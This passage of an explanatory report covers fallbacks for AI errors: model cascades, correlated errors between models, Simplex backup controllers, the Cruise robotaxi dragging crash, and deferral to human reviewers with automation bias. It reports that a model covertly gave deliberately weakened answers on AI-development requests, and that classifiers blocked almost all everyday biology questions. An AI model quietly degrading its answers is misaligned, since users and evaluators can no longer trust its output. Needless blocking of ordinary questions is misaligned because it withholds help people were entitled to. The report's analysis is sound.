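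*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separated the effect of this information from the effect of simply trying again. In the experiment, small code-writing models received different kinds of feedback, including placebos. Showing a model its failing code again gave it no useful information, and telling it that the code had failed made no detectable difference. The useful feedback was the facts from running the code, such as which test it had failed.

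Revising only the programs that fail a test also protects correct programs, as long as the tests are correct. These may be wrong if the same model writes both the programs and the tests. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that tests written by a model are noisy and often share the mistakes of the code they accompany. Wrong code may then pass, and correct code may fail and be revised needlessly.

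Most of the benefit of retrying with error feedback comes in the early rounds. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model added error handling to existing programs and received compiler output and test errors for up to four rounds. Most of the tasks it solved with this feedback needed only one round. With five attempts per task, it solved 84.47%. When the prompt also included relevant context from the rest of the program, it solved 96.22%, so many of the remaining failures were due to information missing from the error messages.

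Starting again can work better than revising. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeatedly repairing one program did worse than generating new ones. That work used competitive programming problems, where the main difficulty was understanding the problem. A model that has misunderstood a problem may keep improving the wrong solution. A fair test of revision therefore has to compare it with new attempts that use the same amount of computing.

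### Asking another model

A larger model may have learned things that the original one did not. In a *cascade*, a small model answers every case. Low confidence serves as the alarm, and the system passes the cases with the least confident answers to a larger model, whose answers replace the first ones.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work and named two conditions for success: the flagged cases must be harder for the small model, and the large model must do better on them. A pair of Claude models came close to the larger model's accuracy while passing on only 7% of the cases. A pair of GPT models passed on 47%, including many fairly easy cases where the larger model improved less on the smaller one's grading.

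Across seven sets of questions, the cascade in *JevCascade* matched the accuracy of its largest model with 1.0 to 6.3 units of computing instead of 11. On some of these sets, however, choosing cases by confidence was no better than choosing them at random.

Passing more cases to another model can also lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a cascade of three models to find several types of false statement in generated text. The most accurate model went first, so the other two could help only if they did better on the cases it was unsure about. For three types, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of the cases. For another type, passing on cases made the results worse at every rate tested.

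### Sending requests to a weaker model

If the concern is misuse, a system may be designed to send flagged requests to a less capable model. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers that look for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

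This alarm signals that a request may be dangerous, not that Fable 5 would answer it wrongly, as the other alarms in this section do. A correct answer may be what makes the request dangerous. The weaker model limits the harm if the request is dangerous and still gives a useful answer if it is not.

Anthropic said at launch that it would tell users each time this happened, and that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The one exception, according to Fortune (2026), was that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. According to WinBuzzer (2026), which describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, Anthropic then apologised and promised to send the requests visibly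 to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for versions up to Fable 5.2. Users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. They can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers who use the model's API have to set up the fallback themselves. The classifiers also check files and search results, so they may flag a conversation for text the user never typed.

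Many of the diverted requests are harmless, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

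The best evidence on wrongly diverted requests comes from biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier reduced biology diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, at least that share of the earlier diversions was unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Anthropic has since named biology among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates, but its help page does not give the rates.

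*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports outside tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when flagged questions were diverted to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when each flagged question counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the full set. These are exam questions, so nearly all of the diversions were probably unnecessary, but they did little harm because Opus 4.8, the weaker model, could usually answer correctly.

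Performance dropped more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those where Opus 4.8 took over. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. The testers also found the notices easy to miss, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

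### When both models are wrong

A second model can correct an error only if it gets the same input right. Suppose model A is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and model B in 50. With the alarm rates used earlier (60% of errors and 2% of correct outputs), a monitor raises 60 true alarms and 18 false ones on A's outputs. After each alarm, the system uses B's output instead.

B is right 95% of the time, but the number of flagged errors it corrects depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. If the two models' errors are independent, B is wrong on 5% of A's errors and corrects 57 of the 60 flagged ones. If all 50 of B's errors fall on cases that A also gets wrong, B is wrong on half of A's errors and corrects only 30 of the 60.

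Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases that both models get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For models A and B, this is 0.5% if ρ is 0, and 5% if ρ has its highest possible value, about 0.69. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. The middle row of the table uses this value.

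| Correlation of errors | Cases both models get wrong, in 1,000 | Flagged errors that B corrects, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 57 |
| 0.25 | about 21 | about 47 |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 50 | 30 |

False alarms matter little in this example, because B is wrong on at most about 1 of the 18.

The example assumes that the monitor catches shared errors as often as other errors, but a monitor based on confidence may catch fewer of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap and expensive models that grade text. The expensive model repeated 80% to 93% of the errors that the cheap model made when it was most confident. A cascade keeps these confident verdicts, and checking them with the expensive model would have corrected few of the errors.

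Other pairs of models share fewer errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge called JEV made 75 errors on a standard test, and GPT-6 made only 15 of the same errors. GPT-6 could therefore correct up to 80% of JEV's errors if the monitor flagged them all.

Choosing a model from a different company helps less than one might expect. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations. The correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

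More accurate models may also make more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Pairs of more accurate models still share fewer errors in total if they make few enough errors, but agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

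Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and often outvoted the ones that were right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found some open-ended mathematics and programming questions that every model got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions.

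Operators can detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other 4 pairs, in which both models accept only the false statement.

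## Safe default actions and backup controllers

An alternative prediction helps only if it is correct, but a machine that moves can often avoid harm without a correct prediction, by taking a safe default action or switching to a backup controller. Developers choose both before deployment and can test them far more thoroughly than the learned model. Either response still has to start in time and suit the situation.

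### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a backup controller is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that selects which one is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. The advanced controller is now often a neural network.

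The switch relies on a monitor that checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over now. The monitor need not judge whether the learned controller's output is right, so the learned controller can make many mistakes in a wide, empty car park without causing an alarm. A good command can also cause an alarm if it would leave the simple controller too little room, as may happen in a narrow street.

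*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines whose learned parts are too complex to verify in full. Under Simplex, the learned controller stays in control only while the conditions for safety hold.

Other designs leave the learned controller partly in charge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with Simplex. A *safety filter* changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region it may turn on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. *Blending* mixes the commands of both controllers, and the mixture can be worse than either. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into it.

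### The recoverable region

The switch to the backup controller has to happen while the machine is in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine to safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. A state is a list of numbers that describe the machine at one moment, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle. Outside the recoverable region, switching no longer guarantees safety.

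Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle and the backup controller can only brake in a straight line. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* its deceleration, τ the delay before the brakes take hold, and *d* the distance to the obstacle. The car covers *v*τ during the delay and *v*² / (2*a*) while braking, so the state is recoverable only if

*d* > *v*τ + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23.0 metres to stop. The table gives the distance for other speeds and for a wet road.

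| Speed | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | 12.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 31.1 m |
| 100 km/h | 78.2 m | 110.3 m |

In practice the switch has to act earlier, because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the learned controller keeps control for a tenth of a second after each check and may accelerate during that time. At 3 m/s², the car would travel 1.4 metres before the next check and then need 23.9 metres to stop, so the switch has to act at about 25.3 metres. In general, the switch must predict the worst state that the learned controller could reach before the next check, and hand over control unless that state is still recoverable.

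Jäger and colleagues point out that overestimating the region makes the machine unsafe, while underestimating it makes the backup take over needlessly early. A car on a wet road that assumes the road is dry, and so starts its stop 23 metres from an obstacle, will hit it at about 29 km/h. A car on a dry road that assumes the road is wet starts its stop 8 metres too soon.

Most machines have no such simple formula. Nesti and colleagues worked with a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. A small neural network balanced the rod, with a simple linear controller as the backup. The researchers approximated the recoverable region by the states for which

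*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1,

where *P* is a fixed matrix that makes this region as large as possible while the backup can still recover from every state in it. The value is 0 when the rod is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and switched to the backup when the value reached 1. The network regained control only when the value fell below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the controllers alternate rapidly. In one test, a hard push caused the network to drive the rod towards a fall. The backup took over and steadied the rod, and then the network resumed control.

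Nesti and colleagues also simulated pendulums whose properties differed from the model by 5%, and the backup did not fail from any state they sampled on the edge of the region. They note that such sampling cannot prove safety. Their monitor checked the current state rather than the predicted next one, because computing time was limited and the estimated region was already cautious, but they acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted state.

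### Learned controllers with a backup

The same researchers built a backup for a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor defined three zones by the distance to walls and obstacles. In the outer two, the backup capped the rover's speed at 1.5 and 1 metres per second. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could resume. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

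In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The backup capped the speed where necessary, and the rover finished the course without stopping. However, the zones at the sides had to be narrow because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and wider zones would have caused many needless stops.

Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce needless switching. A fixed recoverable region must allow for the worst conditions the robot might meet, so it is smaller than necessary in most conditions. They calculated regions for many ranges of conditions in advance, and the robot combined these results to fit its current situation. Their design also has several backup controllers, so the robot can switch to the one that will recover fastest. On a physical robot with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on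 average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

A group that includes Sha tested a backup for a learned driving model in simulation. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a geometric algorithm with provable limits. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

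*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. A low obstacle therefore has to be close before detection is certain. The braking formula turns that distance into a maximum safe speed. If detection is certain only within 23 metres, the car in the earlier example must not exceed 50 km/h.

The researchers then made the driving model fail to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a backup. With a backup, it never crashed, but every run ended in an emergency stop before the car finished the route.

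In another test, the obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless. With the model driving alone, the car finished every run. An earlier version of the backup, which had no information about lanes, braked so often that the car finished only 1 of 10 runs. When the backup could use the model's lane detection, it usually just released the throttle, and the car finished 7 runs.

In a separate test, the car's planner received the obstacle's position before the backup intervened, so it could steer around the obstacle. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

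### Where stopping is safe

Stopping is the most common default for a car. Engineers call the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, the standards body SAE's vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the risk need not be the lowest possible.

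After an alarm, a self-driving car can stop in its lane or pull over first. Stopping in the lane is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a motorway the traffic behind may hit the car, and outside a fire station the car may block an emergency vehicle. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to rely on its sensors, software and map to do it, and the alarm means one of them may be faulty.

Public pressure can affect this choice. In 2023, stranded Cruise robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco and obstructed emergency crews. (Waymo's cars later caused similar blockages there during a blackout.) Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's strandings may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly.

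Stopping can also be dangerous for robots. Gao and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls. Cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop its load. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 therefore distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power still on. An arm that holds a heavy part above the floor may need the third kind.

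### A random default in a health study

When every option is nearly harmless, the default can be much cruder. Oralytics is a programme for people at risk of dental disease that uses a phone app and an electric toothbrush that records brushing. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, a learning algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging message. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 participants who each took part for 70 days, for a total of about 11,000 decisions.

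*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chose at random, with equal probability, whether to send a message when its algorithm could not get the data it needed. The alarm here signals missing data rather than a doubtful output, but in both cases the system must act without a trustworthy answer.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes two further rules. If a participant's app did not receive the latest schedule of messages, it followed the last one it had received. If data were missing or damaged, the algorithm left them out of its updates so that one fault would not affect later decisions.

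At worst, a random choice meant one unnecessary message or one missed reminder, but the same rule would be reckless for insulin doses. The researchers knew the probability of each random choice in the trial, so they could still include these decisions when estimating whether the messages worked.

Even here, a fallback could not fix every problem. It cannot take back messages already sent, for example, and Trella and colleagues note that a system may discover only at the end of a week that it has sent someone too many.

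### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

A driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a road in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined their reports into a single timeline.

At 9:29 p.m., an empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman began to cross against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

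| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
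| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the robotaxi |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Their predicted paths pointed to a possible collision, but the software did not account for this, and the robotaxi did not slow down. The software issued the command to brake half a second after she entered the robotaxi's lane. By then it no longer classified her as a pedestrian. It had detected only that something occupied the road ahead, which was enough to trigger emergency braking.

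Cruise maintained that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her", but according to Exponent's analysis, which Koopman cites, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the contact.

The worst error came after the impact, when a collision detection subsystem had to choose between pulling over and staying put. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the subsystem based the choice on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The front bumper had hit the woman, but the subsystem classified the crash as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over.

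The robotaxi therefore moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries. The manoeuvre could not have cleared the lane because the robotaxi was already in the outermost one, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map data.

A camera on the robotaxi's left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

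California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not pointed out the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time of the meeting. Cruise had planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems disrupted the playback. The investigators did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead the regulators.

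In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would have one every ten months at the higher rate and about every eight years at the lower one, so ordinary road testing could easily miss the fault.

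Cruise said that with the new software the robotaxi would have stayed where it was. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations.

### Whether remote staff could have acted in time

Under Cruise's design, no remote operator could have prevented the pullover. The robotaxi paused for only 0.05 seconds before pulling over, and remote staff in Arizona connected up to five seconds after the impact, when the dragging had already begun. Even an immediate command to stop could only have shortened the dragging.

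The result might have been different if the robotaxi had waited. The staff received video and sound with a slight delay, and reported seeing the woman land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, which was enough information to keep the car still. Waiting would have added little delay for other traffic, because the car had to stay there anyway until emergency crews freed her.

However, the human response to the crash is a reason for caution about human review. The remote centre described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise's response team still rated it minor 20 minutes after the impact. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Firefighters later asked the remote staff not to move the car while they freed the trapped woman.

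Koopman concludes that a car should briefly wait for remote help after a collision, even under public pressure to clear the road. It should also locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves. He argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A driver in the car could have noticed the danger and kept the car from dragging the pedestrian.

Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a sequence. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which events are plausible should not replace systematic safety engineering. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

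Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said its own technical analysis agreed with Exponent's. But the investigators had not been asked for safety engineering recommendations, and the recall report contains no commitment to wait for a person after every collision. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both investigation reports present the company as favorably as possible, since its stated goal was to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

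### When the fallback repeats the error

The emergency stop worked without identifying the woman, because the software only had to detect that something was in the way. To then choose between staying put and pulling over, it had to determine what the car had hit and where the woman was now.

The software misidentified the type of collision for much the same reason that it had lost track of her. When she was close to the car, its body hid much of her from the lidar. The software classified the collision using tracking data from just before the impact, which were already poor, so the fallback was affected by the same error that had made it necessary.

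Bansal and colleagues express this danger mathematically. Suppose a processing step feeds data to an obstacle detector, and a backup checks that detector. If the backup has its own source of data, a fault in the shared step cannot get past it, provided that the backup itself works. If the backup uses data from the same step, the fault may disable both. The probability that it then reaches the planner is

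*f*₁ × *f*₃,

where *f*₁ is the probability that the detector's fault spreads to the planner, and *f*₃ the probability that the original fault also spreads to the backup. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, 45% of such faults get through instead of none.

For this reason, Bansal and colleagues prohibit the backup from using anything that the monitored detector depends on. They allow it to use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. However, the driving model in their test produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a dirty sensor might corrupt both at once. The guarantee does not cover that case, in which using the lane information makes a crash more likely than ignoring it.

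Nesti and colleagues ran their rover's network and its monitor on isolated parts of one computer, which protects the monitor if the network's software crashes or is attacked. But the network and the monitor used the same three lidar distances, so if the lidar missed a glass door, the network might drive the rover towards it and the monitor would not intervene.

Gao and colleagues add that a shared power supply, memory or clock can disable a model and its fallback together. They recommend an ordered list of fallbacks, so the system can choose one that does not need the failed part. If a car's cameras may be unreliable, braking in a straight line is more suitable than pulling over, because it requires much less knowledge of the surroundings.

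The same principle applies to the signals that trigger a fallback. In the Cruise crash, wheel slip ended the dragging after the cameras, the lidar and the map had all failed to prevent it. The slip was independent evidence that the car should stop, although it did not show that a person was under the car.

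## How human review works and how accurate it is

Some tasks, such as checking an X-ray for a fracture, need a correct answer, and a safe default action such as stopping a car cannot provide one. If no automatic prediction is reliable enough for such a task, the system can defer the case to a person. This helps only if the reviewer gets the deferred cases right more often than the model would have.

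### Choosing which cases to defer

The oldest rule for this choice comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Chow let a classifier refuse to answer and gave each refusal a fixed cost. Suppose an error costs 1, a refusal costs *c*, and the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should refuse whenever

1 − *p* > *c*.

If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should refuse every case in which *p*, the probability that its prediction is correct, is below 90%. The simplest monitors also use a confidence threshold, but this rule sets the threshold according to how bad a refusal is relative to an error. The rule works only if *p* is accurate, and models are often overconfident.

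Research on *selective classification* measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it can decline to answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers itself, and *selective error* is its error rate on those cases. Selective error usually falls as coverage falls, because the model first declines the cases it is least certain about.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from wildlife conservation. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take huge numbers of photographs, most with no animal in them. A model scores each photograph between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system defers those with mid-range scores to a human. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, so coverage was about 99%. The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs and 97.8% of the rest.

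Those rates imply about 3,800 errors, of which about 550 were among the deferred photographs. Even perfect reviewers would have cut the overall error rate only from about 2.5% to 2.2%. To catch more errors, the system would also have to defer many more photographs that the model had labelled correctly.

Chow's cost *c* is the same for every case. *Learning to defer* replaces it with an estimate of how well a particular expert would do on the case at hand. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state the ideal rule. Let *η*(*x*) be the probability that the model's best answer to an input *x* is right, and *α*(*x*) the probability that the expert is right. The system should defer if

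*α*(*x*) > *η*(*x*).

With several experts, it should choose the one with the highest *α*(*x*). If a review has its own cost, *α*(*x*) must exceed *η*(*x*) by more than that cost.

### When deferral makes things worse

Suppose a car can send images of road signs to a remote operator, and each review counts as 5% of an error. The operator's accuracy varies with the image. If it were 95% on every image, a deferral would have an expected loss of 10% of an error, half from the operator's mistakes and half from the review. Chow's rule would then set the model's confidence threshold for deferral at 90%.

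| Image | Model's chance of being right | Operator's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, but partly behind a branch | 85% | 97% | Defer | Defer |
| Blurred by rain | 60% | 50% | Defer | Keep |
| Sharp and familiar | 98% | 99% | Keep | Keep |

The model's confidence is lowest on the blurred sign, but the operator sees the same blur through a compressed video link. In 100 such cases, the model would be right 60 times and the operator 50 times. Because the model's confidence is low, Chow's rule would send all 100 cases to the operator, which would add 10 errors.

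The two probabilities are hard to estimate. Many methods train one network to score every label and every expert together, as if "send it to this expert" were another label. Montreuil and colleagues show that in a common version, a perfectly trained network's scores equal the probabilities divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' probabilities. For the blurred sign, the model's 60% becomes a score of 0.40 and the operator's 50% becomes 0.33. With four identical operators, the scores are 0.20 and 0.17. The model still scores higher, but the gap is half as large, so a smaller training error can reverse the decision. Montreuil and colleagues' method avoids this by giving each expert a separate output.

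A system also needs each expert's past decisions to learn where that expert fails. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) present a method that can start from as few as 20 labelled examples per expert. They tested it on simulated experts. On two of the image collections, these experts were always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, a regular pattern that real reviewers rarely show.

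*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, the best-known system of this kind in medicine. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and does not use the medical images. It learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis in a few hundred past cases, and works out at which scores clinicians are more accurate than the model. It then accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers the cases in between to a clinician.

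On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical procedure without missing more cancers. In simulations, it also cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. But these tests used historical records of decisions that clinicians had made in their ordinary work, without being told that an AI had passed them the case. The results therefore depend on the assumption that being told would not have changed their decisions.

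### Reviewers on deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption on the Serengeti photographs. They recruited 198 people online, and each judged whether animals were present in 80 deferred photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no information about the AI's decision and 61.9% of the time when they were told that it had deferred, perhaps because they then expected a hard photograph and concentrated more.

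Both figures are far below the 96.1% that individual volunteers achieved on a set that also included easy photographs. An operator who knows only a reviewer's average accuracy may therefore greatly overestimate how accurate that reviewer will be after an alarm.

The participants also did worse on the photographs that the model had got wrong. They were right on only about 51% of these, which is no better than guessing, compared with about 66% of those the model had labelled correctly. If reviewers were right on 62% of all 1,297 deferred photographs, they would give about 55 more correct answers than the model in 150,000.

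In a later experiment, doctors did better without a deferral message than with one. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them. For each cause, the clinicians decided whether to give the matching treatment.

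Each clinician judged three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw every AI prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the predictions the researchers knew to be wrong, plus a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
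|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The overall fall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. For respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be the more harmful error.

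Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no prediction for a disease, some clinicians took this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though all the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that it was not one. They also still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient, which may have drawn their attention to those diseases. Bondi's participants answered only one question per photograph, so neither effect could occur.

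Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also contained more physicians who had finished their training.

Automatically reversing every withheld prediction would have been right about 89% of the time, because each decision was a yes or no and about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. That figure depends on a monitor that had access to the correct answers. With a real monitor, automatic reversal would be more accurate than these clinicians only if more than 55% of the predictions the monitor flagged were wrong.

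### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. It matters for human review because many systems show the reviewer the output that caused the alarm, and that output is more likely than usual to be wrong.

The most striking measurements come from breast screening. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

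| Radiologists' experience | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was misled by many of the wrong suggestions. The review cautions that these figures may not apply in clinical practice, because the radiologists were not using a real AI system that they had worked with before.

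In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at fewer points per second on these images when they had the AI.

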